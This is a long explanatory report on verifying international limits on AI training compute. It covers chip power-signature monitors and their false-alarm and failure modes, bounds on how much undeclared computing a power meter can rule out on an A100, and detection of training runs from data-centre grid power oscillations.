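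The monitor raised one false alarm in about 8.8 hours of declared work on the test day. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm occurred. It generated text for only 28.5 minutes and read no prompts.

The absence of alarms in 28.5 minutes is weak evidence. If false alarms occur at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in that time is

e^(−0.475λ),

which is still 5% when λ is 6.3. The true rate during text generation could therefore be as high as six an hour. For idling, the equivalent upper limit is 0.6 an hour.

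A large site multiplies even a low rate. If each of 10,000 idle GPUs raised one false alarm every 8.35 hours, the verifier would receive

10,000 / 8.35 ≈ 1,200 alarms an hour.

No one has tested whether the rate holds for other chips, and one alarm is too few to estimate it well. But inspectors couldn't visit a rack every time a monitor went off.

Stricter alarm rules might help less than expected. If 0.1% of idle windows exceeded the threshold independently, three in five would do so only about once in three years, but this happened within 8.35 hours. Errors tend to cluster because the windows overlap and whatever makes one of them unusual may last for several seconds.

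A verifier could instead look for alarms on many chips at once. If 1,200 false alarms an hour each lasted ten seconds, three or four of the 10,000 GPUs would be in alarm at any moment, on average. A hidden training run on 1,000 GPUs would keep about 1,000 in alarm. This method works only if false alarms on different chips have separate causes. A software update across the whole site, for example, could set off every monitor at once.

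Baker and colleagues suggest another use of signatures that tolerates occasional errors. The verifier counts the chip-hours whose signal matches verified, declared work and treats the rest as unexplained. If the check wrongly flagged 0.6% of the work on 10,000 GPUs, it would leave 60 chip-days unexplained each day, or 6,000 over 100 days. Reaching the illustrative threshold of 10^26 operations discussed earlier would take about 2.9 million chip-days. The verifier could therefore ignore the errors when checking for work on that scale, provided that the check flagged hidden work and the operator couldn't easily imitate a declared signature. Baker and colleagues regard the second condition as an open question.

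### Loud and silent failures

The check depends on its reference, which has two parts: the recordings that teach the model what declared work looks like, and those that set the threshold. An honest mistake in either part can ruin it. Suppose that the operator declares text generation, prompt reading and idling, but the inspectors record only text generation. Kimpson tested two versions of this mistake:

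| Model learned from | Threshold set with | Hidden episodes | Declared idling | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three activities | Text generation and idling | All 188 found | One alarm in 8.35 hours | None |
| Text generation | Text generation | Alarm already on at the start of 164 | In alarm 99.97% of the time | Loud |
| Text generation | Text generation and idling | All 188 missed | No alarms | Silent |

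In the second row, idling is missing from both parts of the reference, so the check treats it as undeclared and sounds the alarm almost continuously. Such a monitor is useless, but inspectors can tell from the constant alarms that something is wrong and can record the missing activity.

In the last row, the monitor missed every episode of hidden training and raised no alarm on declared work, so to an inspector the operator would have looked perfectly compliant. The model was trained without idle windows, so it gave them high scores. Half of the windows used to set the threshold were idle, and the threshold had to be high enough that only 5% of all these windows exceeded it. This raised it from 0.569 to 0.786, above the scores of the hidden training.

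One omission can also hide another. The model omitted prompt reading in both faulty versions. The check flagged all prompt reading at the lower threshold, which exposed the omission, but flagged none at the higher threshold.

A single model trained on all three activities accepted all three, even though reading prompts and generating text load the chip quite differently. The verifier has to record every declared activity but does not need a separate detector for each.

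### Testing the monitor with known training

A monitor that raises no flags may be broken, so a verifier has to test it periodically with work it should flag. Kimpson used recordings of ordinary, undisguised training from the same GPU. The working monitor flagged 100% of the windows and the silently failing one flagged 0.17%, so a single test would have exposed the fault.

Passing this test does not prove that a monitor works. Ordinary training is very different from the declared work, so a monitor whose threshold is somewhat too high may still catch ordinary training but miss hidden training that looks more like the declared work. Kimpson therefore recommends testing with examples that resemble the declared work as closely as hidden training might. This means the verifier still needs some examples of hidden training, if only to test the monitor.

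The verifier should also test the monitor on new recordings of declared work. If one activity triggers the monitor every time it occurs, the inspectors have probably left that activity out of the reference. Both kinds of test would require the operator's cooperation, because somebody has to run a known program on the monitored chip.

### Making a reference that lasts

If prohibited work runs while the verifier records the reference, the monitor can fail to detect that work and raise no alarm, so inspectors have to witness the recording.

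That would be a significant concession, because an inspector has to see enough of the code to be confident that the approved program is the one running. Scher and Thiergart are unsure how much access this would take. They suggest that inspectors might have to live on site for a time, with limited contact with their home country. They also point out that the field moves fast, so the secrets an inspector learns may be out of date within months or a couple of years.

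The inspectors would have to come on several days, because the signal from the same program varies. In a rough check, Kimpson built a reference from ten windows of text generation, taken from about four minutes of one recording. It flagged 11% of the rest of that recording and 29% of text generation from other days. The full reference, which covered several days, flagged only five of 850 windows of text generation recorded over five days, all five at the start of a recording.

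Idling was less stable. The check flagged 9% of the idle windows that had helped set the threshold, but only 0.1% of those from the day before. The equipment may be part of the reason. Kimpson's instrument took 200,000 readings a second, so it could not properly record fluctuations faster than 100,000 a second. The set-up had no filter to remove these faster fluctuations first, so they showed up as false, slower ones. The false signal was negligible during training, but an idle chip draws so little current that the false signal could have been up to 13 times as strong as the real one. A better instrument might therefore produce a different threshold.

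Five days is also a short time for a service that may run for months. Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to need access to the code again whenever the operator introduces a type of work with a new signature. An operator that often changed its models or software would have to either admit inspectors often or put up with many alarms.

### The meaning of an alarm

Kimpson's results confirm that an alarm is evidence of undeclared work, but not specifically of training. When Kimpson ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. A classifier that had learned from examples of training never flagged them.

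A higher score is not stronger evidence of training either, because hidden training, ordinary training and non-AI programs all scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The check also flagged every window of a run that did all the calculations of training but discarded each update, leaving the model unchanged. So even an inspector who knew that the chip had done training calculations could not conclude that a new model existed.

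This is less of a drawback under an agreement than elsewhere. Detectors of unusual behaviour often perform badly because permitted behaviour has no clear limits and people keep doing new, harmless things. An agreement can set those limits by requiring operators to declare everything they run, so that any undeclared work breaks the rules even if it is harmless.

An operator may still have a good explanation for an alarm, such as an emergency repair or a paperwork mistake. Kimpson compares an alarm to an "anomaly" in nuclear inspections. The IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate, defines an anomaly in its 2022 safeguards glossary as an unusual condition that might result from misuse of nuclear material or equipment, among other causes. An anomaly gives inspectors a reason to investigate but doesn't prove misuse. Scher and Thiergart suggest that after an alarm, inspectors could review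 the relevant code and decide whether the operator had broken the agreement or the reference needed updating. They leave open how often inspectors could do this and how much they would be allowed to see.

### One chip and one small model

Kimpson's results are the best evidence so far that a signature check can work, but the margin was thin. The lowest score for the hidden training that most resembled declared work was 0.658, against a threshold of 0.629. The threshold was set from only two short recordings and could plausibly have been as high as 0.641. That would leave a gap of just 0.017, when scores for declared work alone ranged from 0.39 to 0.68.

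Small differences between chips could close such a gap. Kimpson used only one GPU, so the experiment did not test whether a reference from one H200 would work on another. If it did not, a site with 10,000 GPUs would need 10,000 references, and the variant Baker and colleagues proposed would fail. The experiment also used one coil for one chip, while a cheaper system might have to monitor several chips with one sensor.

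The model had 168 million parameters, about a sixth as many as the small Llama model from the experiments on weights. The synchronisation pauses of a large training run might make its current easier to distinguish from that of inference, but nobody has tested this with a signature check.

The declared work was equally simple. A commercial site may serve many models to a changing number of users, and the reference would have to cover all of them. Kimpson did not test how much more recording effort a broader declaration would require. Each addition to the reference also widens the range of signals the check accepts, which could make it easier for hidden work to pass as declared.

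The biggest gap is that Kimpson chose the five ways of hiding training in advance and did not adjust them to defeat the check. The five did not include the disguise that had most reduced detection in the earlier classifier experiments. A well-resourced state, the adversary Scher and Thiergart had in mind, could build its own copy of the monitor and keep changing its hidden work until the copy stopped flagging it. Defeating the check this way should be harder than evading a classifier, but nobody has measured how much harder.

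## Calculation and measurement: how much undeclared computing a power meter can rule out

A compute threshold limits the amount of computing, but a signature check can only flag undeclared work, not measure how much computing it did. A power meter can help to estimate that amount, but it registers only total energy, and the energy used per operation varies widely. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much undeclared computing could go unnoticed for this reason, and found that on one data-centre GPU it was a great deal.

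### What one operation costs

A chip's power draw P has two parts:

P = rF + P₀.

F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy each one takes, measured in picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule). The overhead P₀ is the power the chip draws regardless of how many operations it performs, for example through leakage current and cooling. The power reading stays the same if the chip performs twice as many operations per second and each takes half the energy.

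The energy per operation depends on how the transistors switch:

r = αCV² / N.

C is the total capacitance of the chip's logic, which determines how much charge it takes to switch, and V is the supply voltage. In one clock cycle, a fraction α of that capacitance switches and the chip completes N operations. The operator chooses the number format, the data, where the data sit in memory and the voltage, all of which affect r.

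The number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number, has the largest effect on energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues ran matrix multiplications on an Nvidia A100 in every combination of five formats, two memory arrangements and six kinds of data. Energy per operation ranged from 0.786 pJ to 19.5 pJ, a difference of about 25 times. Changing only the format typically changed it by a factor of 13.5. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) reports that a newer chip drew 16.75 watts with 4-bit numbers and about 46 watts with 8-bit ones.

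The data matter too, as they do on a smart card, and multiplying zeros is cheaper than multiplying random numbers. On the A100, the choice of data changed the cost by a factor of 1.88. This agrees fairly well with *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), which reported power differences of up to 67% on an A100 for the same multiplication with different values. According to Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, the chip in that comparison also worked slightly more slowly on random values, at 18.6 trillion operations a second instead of 19.4 trillion. Random values therefore cost about

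1.67 × 19.4/18.6 ≈ 1.74

times as much energy per operation. Tao and colleagues found that data can affect speed more strongly on a newer chip, the B300, where one multiplication took 21% less time with zeros than with ordinary random weights. They tested this in a single run without recording power, so the cause is uncertain.

In the A100 tests, fetching numbers from distant memory instead of nearby memory raised energy use by only 4%, because a large matrix multiplication uses each number many times after fetching it. Kimpson and colleagues expect a larger effect in programs that mostly move data.

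They could not measure the effect of voltage, because the shared computer they used did not let them fix the clock speed, and voltage rises and falls with the clock. They assumed instead that voltage can move about 10% either way, which changes the energy per operation by a factor of

(1.1/0.9)² ≈ 1.5.

Other experiments support the direction of this effect, though not the exact figure. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, lowered the clocks of GPUs that alternated between generating text and training on it. This saved 5–12% of the energy per training token and reduced speed by less than 2%. When separate groups of GPUs did the two jobs, the saving reached 28%, partly because chips waiting for the other group also drew less power.

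The amount of work chips do at a given power can also change unintentionally. *Chopper* (2025) describes training the same model on eight AMD GPUs with two versions of a standard software library. The chips drew almost exactly the same power with both, but their clocks ran 20–25% faster with the newer version.

### From an uncertain cost to a limit

The calculation by Kimpson and colleagues starts from two generous assumptions. The meter is exact and nobody can tamper with it, and the declared work really ran. Suppose the chip did D declared operations and U undeclared ones. The total energy is then

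E = r_D·D + r_U·U + E₀,

where r_D and r_U are the average costs of the two kinds of operation and E₀ is the overhead energy. The verifier knows E and D but none of the other quantities.

An honest operator's declared work might have cost as much as r_hi per operation, with the overhead at its highest. The verifier has to accept any reading up to that level. But the declared work might really have cost only r_lo, with the overhead at its lowest, and the difference could have paid for undeclared work. If an undeclared operation costs at least c, then

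U ≤ [(r_hi − r_lo)·D + ΔE₀] / c,

where ΔE₀ is the gap between the highest and lowest possible overhead.

Kimpson and colleagues express this as a share of the chip's capacity, the number of operations it could complete in the same period at its published top speed, F_max, in the declared format. They call the share β. It is the largest amount of undeclared computing that the meter cannot rule out. If the declared work fills a fraction h of capacity (the utilisation), the energy limit is

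β_en(h) = s·h + b,

with s = (r_hi − r_lo)/c and b = ΔP₀/(c·F_max), where ΔP₀ is the uncertainty about the overhead in watts.

The length of the observation cancels out of both terms. Longer observation averages out the meter's random errors, which this calculation already omits, but it doesn't help the verifier learn how much energy each operation used.

Undeclared work also needs time on the chip. The declared work leaves at most a fraction 1 − h of the period free. If the undeclared work uses a format that runs γ times as fast as the declared one, it cannot exceed

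(1 − h)γ.

β is the smaller of the two limits. A busier chip has more declared work whose cost is uncertain, so the energy limit rises with h, but it also has less free time, so the capacity limit falls. The worst case for the verifier is where they meet:

s·h + b = (1 − h)γ,

which gives h* = (γ − b)/(s + γ) and

β* = γ(s + b)/(s + γ).

### The A100 as an example

In their main example, Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier has confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit numbers. The possible energy per operation then ranges from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ, a factor of two instead of 25.

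To find the least energy that undeclared work could use, they added increasing amounts of it to a fixed ten-second period and measured how much the total energy rose per added operation. Multiplying zeros in 8-bit format used the least, at 0.53 pJ per operation, with a lower confidence limit of 0.51 pJ. Dividing total energy by total operations would have given a figure about 0.26 pJ higher, because the total includes background energy that the chip would have used anyway.

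The overhead came from 25 readings of a chip with no work to do. They ranged from 62.9 watts on a cold card to 96.2 watts just after heavy work. Allowing for a 5% error in the sensor widens the gap to 41.2 watts. Nvidia's published top speeds for the A100 are 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers, so γ = 2. The formula then gives

s = (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 ≈ 2.14,

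b = 41.2/(0.51 × 10⁻¹² × 312 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.26,

β* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26)/(2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16.

A value above one seems impossible, since it suggests that a chip could hide more work than it can do. It arises because β counts capacity in 16-bit operations, while the undeclared work uses 8-bit ones. The worst case occurs when declared work fills 42% of capacity. The other 58% of the time, at double speed, is enough for

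0.58 × 2 = 1.16

times the chip's 16-bit capacity.

If the undeclared work also used 16-bit numbers, β* would fall to 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption for hidden frontier training, because training in 8-bit integers would not produce a competitive model. That may be right for the A100, but newer chips can train with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which cover a much wider range of values than 8-bit integers. Tao and colleagues used such a format in training configurations with up to 1.2 trillion parameters. On those chips, a verifier could not safely assume that hidden training used 16-bit numbers.

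### Between 0.41 and 1.16

The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound that no one has reached in practice. It combines the declared work that uses the least energy, the lowest overhead and the undeclared work that uses the least energy, and a single program may not be able to achieve all three at once. It also assumes the chip's published top speeds. With the speeds that Kimpson and colleagues reached, the bound would be 0.91.

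They also tested how much undeclared work could pass the energy check in practice. On another A100, the largest amount that passed was 0.41 of capacity, at a utilisation of 0.216. The formula allows 0.72 at that utilisation, so the experiment reached a little over half of the bound. The repetition that drew the most power passed by a margin of less than 1%. The worst case for this kind of check therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

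The upper end of this range depends on the clock speed. The chip's clock stayed within about 3% of one speed during the measurements of declared work, but a real operator could choose a much slower speed. If the lower voltage at that speed divided the two lowest energies, 1.10 and 0.51 pJ, by the assumed factor of 1.5, the same formula would give a β* of about 1.5.

### Re-running the declared work

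A verifier could narrow the range of energy estimates for the declared work by running it, with the same data, on its own chips and measuring the energy used. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that this would reduce β* from 1.16 to 0.34.

The estimate assumes that the cost on the verifier's chip matches the cost on the operator's to within 0.05 pJ. Measurements on three more A100s differed by only 2–3%, which supports the assumption for identical chips. But other models of chip, cooling systems or internal software could differ more. If the mismatch were 0.2 pJ, β* would be about 0.54. Even a perfect match would leave

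2 × 0.26/2 = 0.26,

because re-running the declared work reveals nothing about the overhead on the operator's chip.

The verifier must also know what clock speed the operator's chip ran at. Otherwise the verifier might measure the work at one voltage when the operator ran it at another, and β* would stay at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues suggest having the chip report its clock speed in a signed message, having the site lock its clocks, or using an antenna near the rack to pick up the clock from the chip's radio emissions. None of these methods is ready to use, so for now re-running the work would hardly improve the bound.

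Re-running the declared work could still confirm that it took place, as the whole calculation assumes. Until recently this was difficult because different types of chip give slightly different answers. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and each type of chip adds in its own order. An honest operator's results might therefore not match the verifier's.

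Several projects have made progress toward making AI computations exactly reproducible. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run that anyone can check step by step, with results that are identical to the last bit on Nvidia GPUs, ordinary processors and Apple computers. *Hawkeye* (2026) instead leaves the original GPU program unchanged and imitates the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. It exactly reproduced multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-V4 made the training of a frontier model fully repeatable. However, fixing the order of additions slowed matrix multiplication by about 20% in one case.

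With these methods, a verifier can use an Apple laptop to confirm that a training step produced the right numbers, but not to determine how many joules an A100 needed for that step. To tighten the power bound, the verifier needs the same model of chip as the operator.

Re-running the work also requires the operator's code and data. Scher and Thiergart propose a data centre that both sides trust, which would re-run part of the work and report only whether it matched the declaration. They warn that this might require new hardware or very strict security, since governments might come to guard the code and data as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues suggest having the operator's chips certify logs of their work, so that a trusted cluster could check the work later.

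### Assumptions about the hidden work

β* falls further if we assume that the operator is hiding useful work. Multiplying zeros uses the least energy, 0.51 pJ per operation, but achieves nothing. To measure the energy that more useful work needs, Kimpson and colleagues ran one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a public language model, on real text, mostly with 8-bit numbers. Each operation used at least 2.53 pJ, about five times as much as multiplying zeros. Using this higher figure lowers β* from 0.34 to 0.071.

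This assumption is powerful even without any re-running. If 2.53 pJ replaces 0.51 pJ in the original A100 example, the formula gives a β* of about 0.40 instead of 1.16. It also puts the demonstrated 0.41 in perspective. The undeclared operations in that test cost 0.54 pJ each. At 2.53 pJ, the same energy would have paid for only

0.41 × 0.54/2.53 ≈ 0.09

of the chip's capacity.

But the figure comes from just two versions of one layer, and Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that all useful work takes this much energy. The test also ran the layer as it would run during inference, so it didn't measure the energy used in training. An operator has good reason to look for ways to do useful work with less energy, and the trend towards smaller number formats makes it likely that some exist.

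The last reduction concerns the overhead. Leaving out the cold readings, since a chip that is busy throughout the observation cannot be in the cold state that gave the lowest idle reading, reduces the uncertainty from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and β* from 0.071 to 0.059. About 70% of the remaining uncertainty comes from the overhead. A trusted instrument that measured the overhead directly could roughly halve the bound β*, to 0.030.

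Each row of the following table also includes the conditions above it:

| Added condition | Status | β* |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier confirms the declared number format | A capability that depends on a separate check of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Verifier observes clock speed and memory use | A capability that no verifier has yet | Not calculated |
| Verifier re-runs the declared work | A capability, plus an assumption that costs match to within 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
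| Undeclared work costs at least 2.53 pJ per operation | An assumption based on two measurements | 0.071 |
| Chip is never in its cold idle state | An assumption about the monitored chip | 0.059 |

Nobody can yet meet the second condition, so the figures in the last three rows are targets for future research and don't show what a meter could achieve today.

### What the bound means for a threshold

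The value of the meter becomes clearer when compared with simply counting chips. Suppose that the verifier wants to rule out 10^26 undeclared operations in 100 days. If every chip has the same β*, then n A100s could hide up to

β* × n × (312 × 10¹²) × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ β* × n × 2.7 × 10²¹

operations in that time. Without a meter, the verifier has to assume that the chips could spend the whole period on undeclared 8-bit work, which is equivalent to β* = 2. About 18,500 chips would then be enough to reach the threshold. At a β* of 1.16, it would take about 32,000, so the meter less than doubles the size of site that the verifier can clear. At 0.059 it would take about 630,000 chips, a very large improvement.

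This comparison is only illustrative, because Kimpson and colleagues give no formula for a whole site. They measured one chip at a time, using its built-in energy sensor. A meter outside the chip also registers cooling and power-supply losses, which would make the overhead more uncertain. An operator with many chips could also choose how to divide the declared work among them.

The bound might also be too pessimistic, because it uses only total energy, not how power changes over time. A real chip can't change its power draw arbitrarily fast, and a declared schedule would further limit what an operator could do. Kimpson and colleagues expect that a verifier could learn more from a detailed record of power, or from several kinds of sensor together, than from total energy alone, but nobody has calculated how much more.

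### Estimating an honest training run

Two small prototypes from 2026 seem more encouraging. Both estimate the number of operations in a training run, mainly from its power use. The experimenter first ran training programs with known numbers of operations to learn how much energy each operation took, then used that figure to estimate the operations in other runs.

The first prototype used a Jetson board with a single small GPU and 21 training programs that kept the GPU at least 80% busy. The experimenter fitted the estimator to 14 of the programs and tested it on the other seven, repeating this with 200 random splits. Estimates were off by 4.5% on average, but in 59% of the splits at least one estimate was off by more than 10%.

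The second prototype used 88 training programs and two linked V100s, which are data-centre GPUs older than the A100. Adding readings of memory activity and traffic between the GPUs to the power readings raised the median error from 12.9% to 15.1%. A small neural network did best, with a median error of 10.4%.

The experimenter then tried to mislead the V100 estimators. The most effective attempt raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst single estimate was 41% too low. The neural network, which had been the most accurate on honest runs, was also the easiest to mislead. The test was limited because no attempt could use more than twice the GPU time of an honest run, and because the same person designed both the estimators and the attempts to defeat them.

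The 10% error and the β* of 1.16 are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the workload. The estimators were applied to a single known kind of program, in one number format, on the machine that had supplied the examples, and under those conditions the energy per operation is fairly stable. The A100 bound covers every format and kind of data that an operator might choose for undeclared work, including choices that nobody would make for ordinary training. The estimators are therefore better suited to checking an operator who may have made a mistake than one who wants to deceive the verifier.

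Both prototypes also read power from sensors built into the machines, and a dishonest operator could falsify those readings. A verifier that could trust on-chip readings would have little reason to use power, because GPUs contain counters that track arithmetic much more directly. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) estimate utilisation by multiplying the fraction of time that the matrix-multiplication circuits are active by the chip's clock speed as a fraction of its maximum. In controlled tests, with a correction for how the chip divides up matrices, the estimate was within two percentage points of the true utilisation.

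The same counters exposed large errors in the figures that software reported. For one training job on 288 GPUs, the software reported using 54.27% of the chips' capacity, but the counters measured 25.58%. The software's formula did not suit the model's design. An operator could make the same mistake in good faith and declare about twice the true total.

The counters can also differ from a correct declaration because the chip does more arithmetic than the model requires. It processes matrices in blocks of fixed size and fills any incomplete block with zeros. Pedersen and colleagues found that this padding added 2–3% to the arithmetic on average, and up to about 9%, for large matrices whose sizes suited the blocks. A power meter also registers the energy used by these extra operations. An agreement would have to specify whether they count towards its threshold.

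## Simulation and field observation: power measured across a whole data centre

A verifier can learn only a little from a site's total energy use, but second-to-second changes in its power draw may reveal more. Electricity companies already record these changes because large swings can disturb the grid, and their records show that an outsider can see the pattern of a data centre's work. So far, only simulations have tested whether a verifier could use that pattern to catch an operator hiding a training run.

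### Swings that electricity companies have recorded

The best public record comes from Dominion Energy, an electricity company in Virginia. In July 2025, after a power line near a data centre rated at 100 MW went out of service, the company noticed that the power on a neighbouring line was swinging by 10–15 MW every two and a half seconds. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) traced the swings to the data centre, whose power had been cycling in the same way before the outage. The outage had only redirected the flow onto one line, which made the swings easier to notice there, although the timing had suggested that it had made the grid unstable.

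They then went through about a year of readings, starting when the site first drew power in June 2024. The cycle took about 1.4 seconds during the first summer and never returned to that pace. The most common cycle took five seconds. The 2.5-second cycle appeared only after nearly a year. The pace shifted continuously in December 2024 but held steady in 2025.

All of these rhythms are plausible for AI training. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large jobs on Nvidia H100 machines, in which the swings repeated at intervals of one second to tens of seconds. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* cites monitoring reports that link AI data centres to grid oscillations near one cycle a second. According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), each swing appears in the site's distribution units, at the substation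 and at the grid connection. A Texas grid-reliability official has compared AI data centres to steel mills because their power draw changes so fast and by so much.

Mishra and colleagues never identified the program that caused the Dominion swings. They consider talking to customers useful but too slow to rely on for many sites. The record shows that an electricity company can detect the rhythm of a data centre's power use with its own instruments, without the operator's help. But it can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because nobody outside the site knows when training was running.

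There is less field evidence about inference. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) says that repeated, site-wide fluctuations during training are widely documented and that inference does not cause similar patterns. Inference can still cause abrupt changes. In *AI Load Dynamics*, Li and Li (2025) measured a single workstation, where the current to the GPU rose to 20–25 amperes in under 200 milliseconds when a request arrived. These observations are compatible because thousands of unrelated requests aren't synchronised. A verifier should therefore look for regular repetition, not just sudden changes.

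Sudden changes in power draw can also have nothing to do with computing. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reports that on 22 July 2026 about 3,800 MW of computing load in the eastern United States moved to backup power after a single fault on the grid. In some models, a switch to backup power and a drop in computing look identical from the grid side.

### What grid instruments can measure

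The US Department of Energy commissioned a study of whether existing instruments can follow these swings. NASPI, a programme that the department funds to promote precisely timed grid measurements, released the result, Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*. The answer depends on the instrument and on the speed of the swing:

| Instrument | Readings | One swing a second | Twenty swings a second |
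|---|---|---|---|
| SCADA, the ordinary control-room telemetry | One every 1–5 seconds | Too fast to follow | Too fast to follow |
| Phasor measurement unit | Usually 30–120 a second | Accurate | Much too small |
| Waveform recorder | Thousands a second | Accurate | Accurate |

A phasor measurement unit estimates the size and timing of the alternating current's main wave rather than recording the current directly, and the filter it uses weakens fast swings. In one calculation by Chatterjee and colleagues, a swing that repeated 20 times a second shrank by about 80%, while a separate test with one swing a second showed essentially no loss.

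The unit can also report the wrong frequency. In October 2024, one such instrument at a Texas cryptocurrency mine showed swings of 25 MW about 7.5 times a second. A waveform recorder at the same place showed that they were really about 50 MW, 23 times a second. This error, known as aliasing, is the one that distorted Kimpson's recordings of an idle GPU: the readings were too slow to follow the wave. At 30 readings a second, a wave of 22.5 cycles a second looks like one of

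30 − 22.5 = 7.5.

Fast power swings are a serious problem for grid engineers because they can damage the shafts of nearby generators. *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers* (Jenkins, 2026) summarises the study for the department and recommends using both phasor units and waveform recorders. Recorders alone would produce too much data. In a Dominion trial, recorders at 66 substations generated about 3.9 terabytes a day.

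A verifier who needs to measure only the training cycle has an easier task. Phasor measurement units are already common on transmission grids and are accurate at the relevant speeds. A dedicated meter taking ten eight-byte readings a second would produce only about 7 megabytes a day.

Ordinary control-room telemetry is too slow to follow a one-second cycle, but it might still reveal that several sites are working on the same job. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* proposes an index that measures how much of the variation at several substations follows one common pattern. If N substations vary equally and every pair has correlation ρ, the index is

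(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

For three substations, the index is 0.33 if their loads are unrelated and 0.87 if the correlation ρ between them is 0.8. The method separated synchronised periods from normal ones well on a simulated grid with three AI sites. But shared cooling patterns and daily demand also raise the index, so a high value would not by itself be evidence of training.

Slower power records also depend heavily on how a site schedules its jobs. Majumder, Yu and Xie (2026), in *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps*, simulated sites using real job records. When queued jobs such as training shared chips with inference, they used the capacity that users left idle, so total power was steadier than at a site with only one kind of work. A verifier with readings every 15 minutes could easily mistake a mixed site for a quieter one.

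### Equipment that smooths the swings

Electricity companies have good reasons to want the swings removed, even if a verifier might prefer to keep them. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has proposed that a large load should not repeatedly change by more than 10 MW within five seconds. American Transmission Company proposes a limit of 25 MW. If a 300 MW site's power falls by 30% in every training cycle, its 90 MW swings would have to shrink by 89% to meet ERCOT's proposed limit.

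Data-centre owners also benefit from smoothing power demand. Rapid swings are causing batteries, generators and cooling systems to malfunction or wear out far sooner than expected, according to The Star's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centres* (2026). In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia explain that the problem grows with the size of the job and describe how to reduce it.

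One remedy works inside the chip. Nvidia has given its GB200 hardware settings that limit how fast power can rise or fall, hold it above a minimum and delay the drop when work stops. A battery can do a similar job from outside, by charging while the chips wait and discharging while they calculate. This takes a lot of power but surprisingly little energy. If the 300 MW site calculates for two-thirds of each second, its draw during that time is 30 MW above its average, so the battery must supply

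30 MW × 0.67 s ≈ 20 megajoules, or 5.6 kilowatt-hours.

An electric car's battery holds roughly ten times as much energy. The difficulty is that the equipment has to handle tens of megawatts and repeat the cycle 86,400 times a day.

Manufacturers already sell batteries for this purpose, but there is little public evidence of how well they work at a large site. In *AI 데이터센터 전력 '밀리초 경쟁'⋯K배터리 3사, 저장 넘어 제어·안전*, the Korean journalist 황 (2026) describes a computer simulation by the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in which an 800 MW battery reduced the power swings from AI training.

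### Following a rhythm that drifts

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power records a verifier's meter would collect and tested whether a detector could find training in them. Each record lasts five minutes. One large job accounts for 90% of the peak power of the AI work, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The large job is training in half of the records and inference in the other half. The detector therefore has to find a dominant training run at a site where smaller ones are always running.

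The cycle repeats roughly once a second, but its pace varies with the speed of the slowest GPU. On real clusters, slowdowns of tens of percent can last from tens of seconds to hours, and temperature changes over the day shift a run's speed by another 1–2%. A test that looks for a sharp peak at one frequency fails in these conditions, because the peak moves during the recording and its power spreads over many frequencies.

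Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a solution from passive sonar and from searches for gravitational waves, where researchers also have to follow a faint tone that wanders. The detector cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds and calculates a spectrum for each. A 16-second piece can separate frequencies 1/16 of a cycle per second apart, which gives 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. For each frequency k in piece j, the detector calculates a contrast,

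L(k, j) = ln(power at frequency k / median power in piece j).

Taking the median of the same piece prevents a general rise in power from looking like a tone.

The detector then looks for the best path through the 36 spectra, choosing one frequency from each. A path's score is

V = (1/36) × [sum of the contrasts along the path − total number of frequency steps moved].

Moving to a neighbouring frequency subtracts one point from a path's score, so the move raises the score only if the power there is more than e ≈ 2.7 times as high. A real training cycle scores well because a path can stay on it as it drifts. Inference also produces bright spots, but they are scattered, and a path loses more points by jumping between them than it gains.

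There are 23³⁶ possible paths, far too many to check one at a time. The detector instead works through the pieces in order and keeps only the best path that ends at each frequency. This leaves 23 candidates at every stage and still finds the best path overall.

Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that 1% of the records without a large training run exceeded it. The detector then found all of the training runs with moderate drift and 96% with the strongest drift they tried, its lowest rate. A conventional test for a fixed peak found 98% of runs with no drift, but only 59% with slight drift and 23% with moderate drift.

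The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it corresponds to two of 200 simulated records. The true rate for a threshold chosen this way could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 3.6%.

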